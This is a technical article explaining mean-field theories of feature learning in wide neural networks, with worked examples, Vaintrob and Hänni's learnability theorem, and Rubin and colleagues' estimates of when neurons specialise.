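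The two scalings give these terms different sizes:

| | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale ε | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Noise T | κ | κ/N |
| Strength of the error's effect, ε/T | 1/(κ√N) | 1/κ |
| Strength of the neuron's effect on itself, ε²/T | 1/(κN) | 1/(κN) |

In both limits, a neuron's effect on itself disappears as the network widens. The effect of the error also disappears in the standard scaling, but its strength stays constant in the mean-field scaling.

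### Why hidden neurons freeze under the standard scaling

Since both terms vanish, each neuron's weights in an infinitely wide standard network follow the prior. Researchers call the hidden layer frozen, or the network lazy.

Such a network can still learn, because its output adds up a great many tiny changes. The error shifts each neuron's average contribution by an amount proportional to 1/√N. There are N neurons, and the output multiplies their sum by another 1/√N, so the factors of N cancel. Averaged over trained networks, the result is

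f(x) = (1/κ) ⟨K(x, x′) Δ(x′)⟩

where K is the layer's kernel under the prior, and the average runs over the training inputs x′. Statisticians know this as kernel ridge regression. The kernel never changes in response to the labels, so all that the network learns from them is how to weight a fixed set of functions. In Vaintrob's description, learning from the labels happens in a single layer of linear regression.

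This restricts what the network can learn from a reasonable amount of data. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three, and the resulting products are uncorrelated. With P training examples, kernel regression builds its answer out of P functions, K(x, x_1) to K(x, x_P), which do not depend on the labels. On average, these functions can account for at most a fraction P/161,700 of the variance of a product, or about 6% with 10,000 examples. A network whose hidden neurons change during training can concentrate its weights on the three inputs that matter.

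According to Dmitry and Lauren, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent easily learn some functions that a frozen network would need an exponentially large dataset to learn. They add that a frozen network is good enough for MNIST, the handwritten digits of the previous section, so the difference matters only for tasks with the right kind of structure.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows both kinds of behaviour at a single width. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a three-neuron network on two-dimensional inputs. Its output was (α/200) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), so α = 1 corresponds to the mean-field output scale and α ≈ 14 to the standard one. With α = 0.1, the hidden weights grew much larger and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the hidden weights hardly moved. Simon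 and colleagues compare this with a material that deforms in proportion to a small force without changing its internal structure, but rearranges internally under a large one.

The freezing is exact only at infinite width. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Mingard, Nam and Louis (2025) derived a self-consistent theory of the posterior for two-layer networks trained with a form of Langevin dynamics. The theory reduces to kernel ridge regression at infinite width, but at finite width it predicts that networks abruptly align with the function they are learning.

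### The single-neuron law

In the mean-field scaling, only the neuron's effect on itself vanishes. What remains is the distribution of a single neuron's weights:

P(a, w) ∝ P_0(a, w) · exp( ⟨Δ(x) a σ(w·x)⟩ / κ )

Compared with the prior, this distribution gives more probability to neurons whose contribution is positive where the network's output is too low and negative where it is too high. A smaller κ strengthens this effect. In a wide network, removing one neuron hardly changes the error, so Δ is approximately the error of the complete network, and every neuron has the same distribution.

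The error is the field in this theory. It plays the role that the average spin played in the magnet, except that it is a function of the input instead of a single number. The neurons must reproduce it:

f(x) = E[a σ(w·x)] and Δ(x) = y(x) − f(x)

where E is the average over the single-neuron law. To solve the theory is to find an error Δ for which the law, the output and the error all agree.

Once Δ is known, each neuron's weights are a separate draw from P(a, w), so the neurons are conditionally independent, as the method requires. The average of N such draws varies by only about 1/√N, so Δ is nearly the same in every trained network.

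The magnet below its critical temperature had two stable solutions because spins that point up encourage others to point up. Here the feedback has the opposite sign. A larger error makes the neurons contribute more, and this reduces the error. As a result, the equations have only one solution. To see this, suppose that two different errors, Δ and Δ′, both satisfied them, with outputs f and f′. Weighting a distribution more heavily towards some quantity cannot lower the average of that quantity, so replacing Δ by Δ′ must move the output in the same general direction as the field:

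⟨(f′ − f)(Δ′ − Δ)⟩ ≥ 0

But the output is y minus the error, so f′ − f = −(Δ′ − Δ), and the left side equals −⟨(Δ′ − Δ)²⟩, which is negative unless the two errors are the same. The argument assumes that the output is an average over independent neurons of one layer, so it does not carry over to deeper networks, where the layers' kernels are also fields.

### One case solved in full

Let the nonlinearity be the identity, σ(z) = z, and take a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1. Each neuron then has two weights, a and w, and the output is the average of a·w over neurons. Set κ = 1. The single-neuron law becomes

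P(a, w) ∝ exp( −a²/2 − w²/2 + Δaw )

This is a joint Gaussian in a and w. Without the last term, the two weights would be independent. The error Δ couples them, and the standard formula for a Gaussian gives

variance of a = variance of w = 1/(1 − Δ²), covariance of a and w = Δ/(1 − Δ²)

Both weights have mean zero, so the average of a·w is their covariance, and that average is the output. Self-consistency requires the output to be 1 − Δ as well:

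Δ/(1 − Δ²) = 1 − Δ

If Δ were 0.2, the neurons would produce an output of 0.208, but an error of 0.2 requires an output of 0.8. If Δ were 0.8, they would produce 2.22 instead of the required 0.2. The produced and required outputs are equal at Δ ≈ 0.445, where both are about 0.555. Setting them equal gives the cubic equation Δ³ − Δ² − 2Δ + 1 = 0, whose other roots are about 1.802 and −1.247. Neither gives a valid distribution, because the exponential grows faster than the prior falls off when Δ is above 1 or below −1.

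The output of this network equals the covariance of a and w over neurons, which the marginals of a and w do not determine. Each marginal is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.247, and these marginals are compatible with any covariance between −1.247 and 1.247. If the correct answer were −1 instead of 1, the output would be −0.555, but both marginals would be the same. Examining only the incoming weights or only the outgoing weights would therefore show that training had widened their distribution, but not whether the network had learned to answer 1 or −1.

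Solving the same problem in the standard scaling gives a similar average output from quite different neurons. The values below are for N = 10,000:

| | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Covariance of a and w for one neuron | 0.005 | 0.555 |
| Variance of w | 1.000 | 1.247 |
| Spread of the output between trained networks | 0.71 | 0.008 |

The variance of w is also the layer's kernel at x = 1, so the kernel has changed in the mean-field network but not in the standard one. This counts as feature learning because the labels caused the change, even though nothing in the layer resembles a concept a person would recognise. *generalization and infinite width* calls "feature learning" a silly name because it means only that the hidden layers learn at all, and doesn't imply any natural notion of a feature.

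The output of 0.555 fits the target of 1 poorly because κ = 1 is a lot of noise. At κ = 0.01, the output rises to 0.994 and the error Δ falls to 0.006. The error still affects the neurons because their distribution depends on Δ/κ, which rises from 0.445 to 0.616. A network can therefore fit its data almost perfectly while the small remaining error keeps its neurons far from their prior.

The two invalid roots point to a limit of the theory. If the nonlinearity were z² instead of z, the exponent would contain Δaw², which outgrows the quadratic terms of the Gaussian prior at any non-zero error, so the single-neuron distribution could not be normalised. The derivation fails in this case because it ignores the neuron's effect on itself, assuming that a single contribution is small compared with N. With such a nonlinearity, one neuron with very large weights can produce a substantial part of the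 network's output, a form of specialisation.

Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni exclude this possibility in their infinite-width theorems by assuming a bounded activation function, one whose values stay within fixed limits. Vaintrob considers the assumption fairly harmless because a ReLU clipped at a high enough value can replace an ordinary one in any given network, and bounded functions do not perform much worse in practice. But the assumption also excludes the specialization of individual neurons in particular tasks, which, according to the same post, does sometimes occur in real networks.

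### The shape of the neuron cloud

The linear case is unusual in that everything stays Gaussian. In general the law can have a much more complicated shape. The outgoing weight a appears in the exponent only to first order, so averaging over it leaves a simple formula for the incoming weights:

P(w) ∝ P_0(w) · exp( ⟨Δ(x) σ(w·x)⟩² / 2κ² )

The square makes a neuron more probable when its activation correlates with the error, positively or negatively, because a can take either sign. More neurons therefore lie in directions where this correlation is strong, and the cloud develops lobes there.

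The product problem from the previous section provides an example. The inputs x_1 and x_2 are each ±1, the target is x_1x_2, and the nonlinearity is the absolute value. By symmetry, the error is also proportional to x_1x_2. The average of x_1x_2·|w_1x_1 + w_2x_2| over the four inputs is

½( |w_1 + w_2| − |w_1 − w_2| )

which equals the smaller of |w_1| and |w_2|, with a plus sign if the two weights have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. It is zero whenever w_1 or w_2 is zero, and at a given distance from the origin it is largest when they are equal in size.

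Plotting each neuron as a point (w_1, w_2) therefore gives a cloud with four leaves, one along each diagonal direction. At κ = 0.1, the self-consistency condition gives an output of about 0.89·x_1x_2, and at a distance of 3 from the origin, neurons are about 15 times denser along the diagonals than along the axes.

Neurons on the diagonals have pre-activations proportional to x_1 + x_2 or x_1 − x_2. Under the law, a also tends to be positive for the first kind and negative for the second. The population therefore contains many noisy copies of the two neurons in the hand-built network, |x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2|. In the theory, they follow from the target and the prior alone.

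Covariances between a neuron's weights would not have revealed the four leaves. Because the leaves are symmetric, each pair of the weights w_1, w_2 and a has zero covariance over neurons. The computation depends on how a varies with the product w_1w_2, which is a relation among three weights. The linear network of the previous example could store its answer in a covariance only because its output is the average of a product of two weights.

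### Neurons trained one at a time

Dmitry and Lauren tested self-consistency in a trained network using a direct version of the cavity argument. They trained a wide two-layer network on unlimited data with two-component inputs. Its activation function was bounded, roughly a piecewise-linear tanh. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, so, like each input, it corresponds to a point in the plane. After training, the neurons' points formed a clover-leaf shape instead of the round cloud of a Gaussian prior.

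They then kept the trained network fixed as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it. Each new neuron started from random weights and learned to fit the difference between the target and the background's output, without affecting the background or the other new neurons. When the researchers plotted all 2,048 together, the points formed the same clover leaf as the original network, and combining the neurons into a new network gave a very similar loss.

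Neurons trained on the leftover error can together produce the whole output because each one makes up only a tiny share of it, and so barely reduces the error it responds to. In the linear example, an error of 0.445 leads to an average contribution of 0.555 from each neuron, and the average of these contributions is the network's full output.

Whether the new neurons match the background depends on which background is used. When Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with a different background, closer to what a Gaussian process would give, the new neurons did not match it. The same happens in the linear example. If the background gives an output of 0.3, the error is 0.7, and neurons trained against that background have an average contribution of 0.7/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.37, rather than 0.3. The two values match only when the background's output is 0.555.

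The comparison with the wrong background rules out the possibility that neurons trained in this way form a clover leaf regardless of the background. The result supports both assumptions of the method, because a fixed background was enough to determine how the individual neurons were distributed, and the neurons added up to that background.

This is still a fairly weak test. Dmitry and Lauren compared the clouds by eye and reported no measure of how closely they agreed. The background also came from a trained network, so the experiment checks that the solution is consistent but does not predict it from the target and the prior. They describe two-layer networks as a special case, where neurons compute particularly simple functions and the mean field is better behaved than in deeper networks.

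## How neurons that are independent of each other can compute something together

Mean-field theory treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one distribution. Vaintrob says people often object that such a theory cannot describe an algorithm in which many neurons have to work together. The product x_1x_2 is a good test of this objection. It can be positive or negative, but the output of a neuron of the form a|w·x| never takes both signs, so no single neuron of this form can compute the product.

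### Independent draws of neurons

A layer of N neurons can compute the product of two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each either 1 or −1, even when an independent toss of a fair coin determines what each neuron does. A neuron contributes |x_1 + x_2| if its coin lands heads and −|x_1 − x_2| if it lands tails, and the output is the average contribution. If n coins land heads, the output is 2n/N when the inputs are equal and −2(N − n)/N when they differ. With 10,000 neurons, n is typically within about 50 of 5,000, so the output is within about 1% of the product, which is 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ.

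If a fair coin flip decides which of two kinds each neuron is, a network with only two neurons gets two of the same kind half the time. The computation needs roughly equal numbers of both kinds, and in a large layer independent draws are enough to provide them.

The objection conflates an average over networks with an average over inputs. The coins are independent over networks, but over inputs the two kinds of neuron depend on each other as strongly as in the hand-built product network.

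Even across networks, neurons are only conditionally independent, like the spins of a magnet. If a network may have learned either x_1x_2 or −x_1x_2, a single neuron with pre-activation x_1 + x_2 and a positive output weight is evidence that the network learned x_1x_2, and so is also evidence about all the other neurons. The 2,048 neurons that Dmitry and Lauren trained separately show experimentally that neurons can work together without influencing one another.

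### From one layer to the next

The same reasoning extends to deeper networks, but the fields are now kernels as well as the error. In a network with several hidden layers, the pre-activation of neuron i is

h_i(x) = (1/√N) Σ_j w_ij φ_j(x)

where the φ_j are the activations of the layer below. Hold that layer fixed and draw the weights w_ij from their Gaussian prior with variance 1. The values of h_i on any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

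(1/N) Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′) = K(x, x′)

This is the kernel K of the layer below. Two neurons in the upper layer have separate incoming weights, so their pre-activations are independent draws from this Gaussian, which depends on the lower layer only through K. The activations of the upper layer have their own kernel, which sets the distribution of the next layer's pre-activations.

Rubin and colleagues start from the same product of Gaussians, with one factor for each neuron. They assume that each kernel fluctuates so little that its average can replace it. Ringel and colleagues call this step mean-field decoupling and show that the mean-field scaling justifies it.

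Training adds an influence from the layers above. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the resulting distribution of a single neuron's pre-activation. Apart from a term that vanishes in symmetric cases, it is

P(h) ∝ (Gaussian with covariance K) · exp( −Σ Γ(x, x′) σ(h(x)) σ(h(x′)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The function Γ is a second field, which measures how a change in this layer's kernel would affect the fit that the later layers can achieve. A neuron in a middle layer therefore depends on K from below and Γ from above, but not on any particular neuron. Self-consistency requires the neurons drawn from these distributions to reproduce all the kernels, and the output to reproduce the error.

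*Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021) presents an earlier theory of this kind for networks of finite width. In this theory, pre-activations are only weakly correlated between layers and have a Gaussian distribution within each layer. The paper compares this description with the second and fourth layers of a convolutional network before and after training. The result does not cover a layer whose neurons fall into clearly separate groups, because a Gaussian distribution has a single centre.

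### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob describes such groups as jobs. In his simplified picture, each layer has a finite list of jobs and every neuron has one of them. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers may be random, but its distribution depends only on their two jobs. The list can be long, but its maximum length depends on the number of training examples, while the number of neurons is unlimited. To understand the network, one has to understand the jobs and the weights between them, but not which neuron has which job.

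A small Boolean circuit makes this concrete. Let there be four inputs, each +1 or −1, and let the target be x_1x_2x_3x_4. The first layer has four kinds of gate:

- A₁₂ = ½|x_1 + x_2|, which is 1 if x_1 and x_2 agree and 0 otherwise
- D₁₂ = ½|x_1 − x_2|, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise
- A₃₄ and D₃₄, which do the same for x_3 and x_4

The second layer has two gates. S is 1 if both pairs agree or both differ, and M is 1 if one pair agrees and the other differs. With the absolute value as the nonlinearity, these weights produce them:

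| | from A₁₂ | from D₁₂ | from A₃₄ | from D₃₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to S | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| to M | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

The output is S − M. For the inputs (1, 1, 1, −1), only A₁₂ and D₃₄ are 1 in the first layer. The pre-activation of S is ½ − ½ = 0 and that of M is ½ + ½ = 1, so the output is −1, the product of the inputs.

Now suppose each layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron gets one of its layer's jobs at random. About 2,500 neurons have each first-layer job, so we divide the weights in the table by 2,500. Similarly, we divide the output weights by 5,000. The number of neurons with each job varies a little from network to network, so the output is off by about 0.02. Each neuron's job was chosen independently, but the network still carries out a two-step computation.

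The kernel of the first layer shows how the first step becomes available to the second. Write p = x_1x_2 and q = x_3x_4. Averaging over the four jobs gives

K(x, x′) = ¼ + ⅛(pp′ + qq′)

An untrained second-layer neuron, drawn from the Gaussian with this covariance, has the pre-activation

h(x) = ½g_0 + (g_1p + g_2q)/√8

where g_0, g_1 and g_2 are independent standard Gaussian numbers. So before the second layer has learned anything, each of its neurons already receives a random mixture of the two products and a constant. S and M are particular mixtures, with g_0 = 0 and with g_1 equal to g_2 or to −g_2, and training only has to make such mixtures more common. If the first layer were untrained, its kernel would give equal weight to the products of all six pairs of inputs, and p and q would not stand out.

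Deeper networks can have more than one self-consistent solution. The circuit above pairs the inputs as (1, 2) and (3, 4), but (1, 3) with (2, 4) or (1, 4) with (2, 3) would work equally well. A network might use all three pairings at once. But if each network settled on one pairing at random, its neurons would be independent only given that pairing. Vaintrob and Hänni allow for this by describing the infinite-width posterior as a mixture of solutions.

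Describing neurons by their jobs works only when each job has many neurons, so it leaves out gates that depend on a single specialised neuron. It also covers only one circuit at a time, while a real network may have to fit many circuits into the same neurons.

### Cloning a small network

Any small network can be turned into a wide one with the same output by copying every neuron C times. The weight matrix W between two hidden layers becomes a C-by-C block of copies of W, each divided by C. For C = 2, this is

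W → ½ × [ W W ; W W ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.

The table of weights above can serve as W. It has eight entries of ±½, so the sum of their squares is 8 × ¼ = 2. The cloned matrix has 32 entries of ±¼, so its sum is 32 × 1/16 = 2. In general, the cloned matrix has C² times as many weights, and the square of each is C² times smaller, so the sum stays the same.

For the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), A₁₂ and A₃₄ are 1 in the small network, so the pre-activation of S is ½ + ½ = 1. In the cloned network, four first-layer neurons are active, and each copy of S receives ¼ from each of them, for a total of 1 again. Each copy of M receives ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, the same as M in the small network. The output is also the same, because halving the output weights makes up for having two copies each of S and M.

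The first and last layers follow different rules. The inputs have no copies, so the first-layer weights stay the same and the sum of their squares doubles. The output weights are halved, but there are twice as many of them, so the sum of their squares is halved. A comparison of total weight size at different widths therefore has to treat the layers differently.

Cloning shows that a wide network can compute whatever a small one can. Whether such a network is likely under the posterior depends on how improbable it is under the prior. Exact copies have probability zero, so Vaintrob and Hänni let each clone differ slightly from its original. For each neuron, they fix only a limited number of quantities, such as the total weight it receives from each group of clones. All other combinations of its incoming weights stay random, but they hardly affect the output because they respond only to the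 tiny differences between clones of the same neuron.

Fixing one standard Gaussian weight to within 0.01 of the value 1 has a probability of about 0.0048, whose negative logarithm is 5.3. A cloned network pays a price of this kind for a fixed number of quantities per neuron, however wide it is. Its probability under the prior therefore shrinks roughly as e^(−Ns), where s does not grow with N. Vaintrob and Hänni use this rate as their measure of how complex a target is, and call it the reduced entropy:

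s = −(1/N) log P_0(error ≤ ε), as N goes to infinity

In the mean-field limit, the noise T is κ/N, so the benefit of fitting the data also grows in proportion to N. The two can therefore balance at any width.

### Subsampling a wide network

The reverse step keeps a random selection of a wide network's neurons, deletes the others, and rescales the remaining weights. If the neurons are independent draws, the average over n of them differs from the average over all of them by about 1/√n. Reducing the parity network's 10,000-neuron layers to 100 neurons each raises the typical error from 0.02 to about 0.2.

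A small random selection of neurons can approximate the full average on every input at once, because the chance of a large error on any particular input falls exponentially with n, the number of neurons selected. Suppose that a network has 100 binary inputs, which allow about 10³⁰ input strings, and one hidden layer in which each neuron's contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over a random selection of 15,000 neurons has a probability above 99% of staying within 0.1 of the full average on all of these strings. The number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, not the number of strings.

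Hidden layers in the mean-field scaling also keep a lot of randomness from the prior, which makes the proof harder. Vaintrob and Hänni split each pre-activation along the eigenvectors of the kernel. With activations between −1 and 1, the suitably normalised eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. They preserve what the selected neurons do along the few active directions, whose eigenvalues are above a cut-off. Along all the other directions, which they call lazy, they replace the trained values with fresh noise from the prior. The noise is needed because it affects a neuron's average activation. For instance, |h| is 0 when h is 0, but averages 0.80 when h is Gaussian with variance 1. The error from the replacement is proportional to the square root of the cut-off, so a low enough cut-off makes it negligible.

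### A theorem about what wide networks can learn

Cloning and subsampling are the two halves of a theorem by Vaintrob and Hänni about how fast quantities grow with the number of inputs, d. A quantity is polynomial in d if it stays below some fixed power of d. For d = 100, the polynomial d³ is a million, while the exponential 2^d is about 10³⁰.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and has a fixed number of layers, with biases, Gaussian priors and the mean-field output scale.
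- The nonlinearity is bounded, is not a polynomial, and has a limited slope.
- Each input is a string of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and every string is equally likely. The target assigns each string a value between −1 and 1.
- Learning is Bayesian. The weights come from the posterior for the squared error, with a noise level that shrinks no faster than a polynomial in d allows.

Under these assumptions, an infinitely wide network learns a family of targets, one for each d, from polynomially many random examples if and only if a network of some polynomial width does. Learning means that the expected error on new inputs goes to zero. Both conditions are equivalent to the existence of a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, that computes the targets with an error that goes to zero.

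The third condition is not about learning, so the result is rather strong. If a suitably small network can compute a target at all, the infinitely wide posterior will learn it from a polynomial number of examples. Cloning the small network shows that the reduced entropy is polynomial, so the posterior can fit the examples without moving too far from the prior. Subsampling then shows that a network drawn from the posterior agrees closely, on every input, with some network of polynomial width. There is a limited number of substantially different networks of that size, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to rule out those that fit the examples but fail elsewhere.

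The frozen networks of the standard scaling have no such guarantee. By the previous section's counting argument, they would typically need on the order of 10²⁹ examples to learn a product of 50 inputs out of 100. But a fairly small network can compute any such product by counting how many of the chosen inputs are −1.

An earlier post, *infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior*, used a toy model to argue that infinitely wide networks need exponentially more data than Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that favours short programs. It also said that a different initialisation or regularisation would probably fix this. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem supports that guess for Bayesian learning, where the problem comes from how the standard limit scales the weights, not from infinite width itself.

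### What the theorem leaves open

The bounds are polynomial at any fixed depth, but the exponent grows with the number of layers, so they become very large for deep networks. If each layer multiplied the bound by the square of the number of inputs, for example, the bound for 100 inputs would be 10⁸ with two layers and 10⁴⁰ with ten. Vaintrob thinks the bounds can be practical for two or three layers, but calls them horrible for deep networks. He and Hänni are trying to remove the dependence on depth by adding a condition on how smoothly the network responds. Dmitry and Lauren also expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms within deep ones.

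The theorem limits the number of examples needed for learning but not the time it takes. Drawing a network from the posterior could be impractically slow, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that any practical training algorithm would find it. They also take the conditional independence of neurons in deep networks mostly from earlier work, and leave widths between polynomial and infinite to a companion paper. The work is a recent preprint, so other mathematicians may not have checked the long proof yet.

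For interpretability, the most important gap is that two networks can learn the same function with different circuits. The three pairings of the four-input product give the same output on every input, so a narrow and a wide network could agree perfectly and still use different pairings. Subsampling preserves much of the wide network's mechanism because it keeps some of that network's neurons. But it only proves that such a small network exists, and training a small network from scratch might produce a different one. Cloning shows that a wide network can implement a small network's circuit, but the wide network's posterior may put more probability on a different circuit with a lower reduced entropy.

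Vaintrob expects the circuits to be similar in many cases, reasoning that two models that predict the same data well are likely to pick up the same patterns. This is plausible for tasks with one simplest solution, but the theorem does not prove it. Checking it would require comparing the mechanisms themselves for each task.

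## The forms a neuron's distribution takes when a network learns

The self-consistent distribution has different shapes in different networks. Training only widened the Gaussian in the linear network solved earlier, but it gave the network that learned x_1x_2 a cloud with four leaves. Most theories that physicists have solved so far produce one of four forms, or a combination of them. The form matters for interpretability because it determines whether to look for a feature in single neurons, in groups of neurons or only in the layer as a whole.

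### Four distributions

To compare the forms, choose a feature Φ(x), scaled so that its square averages 1 over inputs, and let

s = ⟨h(x) Φ(x)⟩

be a neuron's overlap with the feature, where the average runs over inputs. Each neuron has one value of s. Write G(m, v) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v.

In the unchanged Gaussian process, s follows G(0, λ), where λ measures how strongly the kernel of the layer below contains the feature. Each neuron is a random mixture of everything in that layer, so we can learn little from a single neuron. The layer still passes features on, and according to Rubin and colleagues, their relative strengths stay roughly the same.

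In the stretched Gaussian, s follows G(0, Dλ) with D greater than 1, and the overlaps with other features do not change. The cloud of neurons becomes longer in one direction. Every neuron carries some of the feature, with a random strength and sign, so no particular neuron or group of neurons represents it. The linear network is a small example of this form.

In a mixture of Gaussians, the neurons fall into groups:

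P(s) = Σ_γ p_γ G(μ_γ, v_γ)

Here p_γ is the share of neurons in group γ. This distribution describes the jobs from the previous section statistically, and it also appears in networks that learn modular addition. Interpreting a neuron means finding out which group it belongs to.

In specialisation, a small number M of the N neurons take the value s = μ, far outside the prior, while the rest still follow G(0, λ). Those few neurons can be interpreted individually, and deleting them would remove the feature. In earlier work that Rubin and colleagues cite, the neurons' average jumped abruptly to such a value as the amount of data grew. Jean Barbier and other physicists have extended theories of specialisation to deep networks, but Rubin and colleagues find the equations too complicated to yield simple scaling laws.

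Covariances cannot tell the last three forms apart. The table gives an example with 10,000 neurons and λ = 0.01, where all averages run over neurons:

| Form | Overlaps of the neurons | Variance of s | ⟨s⁴⟩/⟨s²⟩² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | G(0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 3 |
| Stretched, D = 2 | G(0, 0.02) | 0.02 | 3 |
| Mixture | half near 0.14 and half near −0.14, each with a spread of 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
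| Specialisation | 50 neurons at 1, 50 at −1, the rest G(0, 0.01) | 0.02 | 26 |

The fourth moment and a histogram of s can both easily distinguish them, but both require knowing Φ in advance. Along a randomly chosen direction, even a clear mixture tends to look Gaussian.

### How much data learning needs

To predict which form will appear, Rubin and colleagues start from a bound on the number of training examples and compare how improbable each form is under the prior.

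Let the alignment A be the average of f(x)y(x) over inputs, divided by the average of y(x)². A network that has learned the target has A close to 1. The posterior weights each network by exp(−S/2κ), where S is the sum of its squared errors on P examples and κ is the noise strength. This factor is at most 1, even for a perfect fit. To get probabilities, one divides by the average of the factor over the prior. That average is at least exp(−Pk/2κ), where k is the mean squared error of a random network, because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. Therefore

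posterior probability of A ≈ 1 ≤ e^(Pk/2κ) × prior probability of A ≈ 1

Learning succeeds only if the left side is close to 1, which requires roughly

P ≥ (2κ/k) × (−log of the prior probability of A ≈ 1)

For example, suppose the target and the output of a random network both have variance 1, so k = 2, and let κ = 1. If only a fraction e^(−100) of random networks align with the target, training needs at least 100 examples. Vaintrob and Hänni's reduced entropy from the previous section is a similar logarithm divided by the width.

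The prior probability is usually too hard to compute. Rubin and colleagues instead guess a form for the neurons that would let the network succeed, and estimate its cost:

E = Σ_i Δ_i + 1/⟨y, K, y⟩

E is called the variational energy. Each Δ_i is the energy added by moving neuron i's distribution away from the prior. Ignoring constant factors, it is 0 for an unchanged neuron, D for one whose distribution is strongly stretched, and μ²/λ for one that specialises. In the last term, K is the kernel of the final hidden layer, and ⟨y, K, y⟩ is the average of y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over pairs of inputs. This term is large when that layer represents the target only weakly, because the output weights must then be improbably large.

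The method predicts the form with the lowest energy, and that energy gives the scale of the required sample size. Different neurons and layers can take different forms, so the method also covers combinations. The result is an estimate rather than a strict bound, because the sample-size inequality bounds P from below while a guessed form can only overestimate the energy, so the two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions.

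### A comparison in a two-layer network

In one example, the d inputs are independent Gaussians, and the target depends on the input x only through z = w_*·x, where w_* is a single direction in the input space. The target is z³ − 3z, suitably normalised. The network has N hidden neurons, the standard scaling, and the S-shaped activation function erf. Each hidden weight has a prior variance of 1/d, so a neuron's overlap with the useful feature, z, has variance λ = 1/d.

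If the neurons stay unchanged, they add nothing to the energy directly. But the kernel spreads its strength over about d³/6 cubic products of the inputs, so the target's strength in it is only about 1/d³, which makes the energy about d³.

If all the neurons stretch along z, they cost ND in total. The strength of z in the kernel rises by a factor of D, and that of its cube by D³. The energy is

ND + (d/D)³

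A larger D increases the first term and reduces the second. The best compromise is D of order (d³/N)^(1/4), which gives an energy of order (Nd)^(3/4).

If M neurons specialise with μ = 1, each costs μ²/λ = d. The kernel gains a term of strength M/N along σ(z), which overlaps substantially with the target because the nonlinearity turns z into a function with a cubic part. The energy is

Md + N/M

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at M = √(N/d), and is then of order √(Nd).

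| Form | Energy | When N grows in proportion to d | At N = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | d³ | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Stretched | (Nd)^(3/4) | d^(3/2) | 1,000 |
| Specialised | √(Nd) | d | 100 |

The table omits all constant factors, so only large differences between its entries are meaningful. Specialisation is favoured here, although it is very unlikely for any given neuron. With d = 100, an overlap of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean of the prior. One such neuron is still more probable under the prior than a moderate change to all 100 neurons.

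The energy of specialisation grows with the width, while the energy of the unchanged form does not, so the unchanged form has the lower energy once N exceeds d⁵, which is ten billion neurons for 100 inputs. This is how the freezing of hidden neurons under the standard scaling appears at finite width. Under the mean-field scaling, the last term of the energy is N times larger. The best M becomes N/√d, and specialisation has the lower energy at any width. With 100 inputs, one neuron in ten would specialise. A group that makes up a fixed share of a wide layer is one component of a mixture, so the boundary between specialisation and a mixture depends on how the network grows.

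To test the two-layer predictions, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 300 networks with Langevin dynamics. As the theory predicts, the number of examples at which learning began grew in proportion to d when N = d, and the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d) when d was fixed at 40. However, the researchers counted learning as having begun at an alignment of 0.1, while the derivation assumes an alignment close to 1. The experiment therefore supports the scaling with d more than any particular sample size.

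### Three layers and attention

The same bookkeeping works for networks that are much harder to solve exactly. With two hidden layers of widths N_1 and N_2 and the same cubic target, Rubin and colleagues compare three patterns:

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | d³ |
| Unchanged | A few neurons specialise on z | √(N_2 d) |
| A few neurons specialise on z | All neurons shift slightly towards the target or its negative | (N_1 N_2 d)^(1/3) |

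The slight shift is called magnetisation. It has the same formula as a mixture of two groups, one centred slightly below zero and the other slightly above.

The energy of the third pattern increases with N_1, but that of the second does not depend on N_1. Specialised neurons should therefore shift from the first layer to the second when the first layer is wide enough. The two energies are equal at N_1 = √(N_2 d), again up to a constant. In networks with d = N_2 = 10, the number of specialised neurons in the first layer initially grew as the cube root of N_1, as predicted. As N_1 increased further, neurons in the second layer began to specialise on z, and the distribution in the first layer approached an unchanged Gaussian.

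This is an impressive prediction for a one-page calculation. It also shows that widening a network can move a feature from one layer to another even when the task stays the same, so an interpretation of a narrow network may not hold for a wide one. But ten inputs and ten neurons are very few for a theory of large networks, and the exponents would be more convincing if they held over a wide range of sizes.

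The last test used an attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. The input was a sequence of L positions with d numbers at each, and the target summed products of one number at one position with two numbers at another. An unchanged layer has an energy of Ld³. If a few of its H attention heads specialise in the relevant numbers, the energy is √(HLd³). For d = 8 and L = 180, Ld³ is about 92,000 and √(Ld³) is about 300. Rubin and colleagues trained layers with two heads, d of 8 or 16, and sequences of up to 720 positions. When they plotted alignment against P/√(Ld³), the results for different lengths fell on a single curve.

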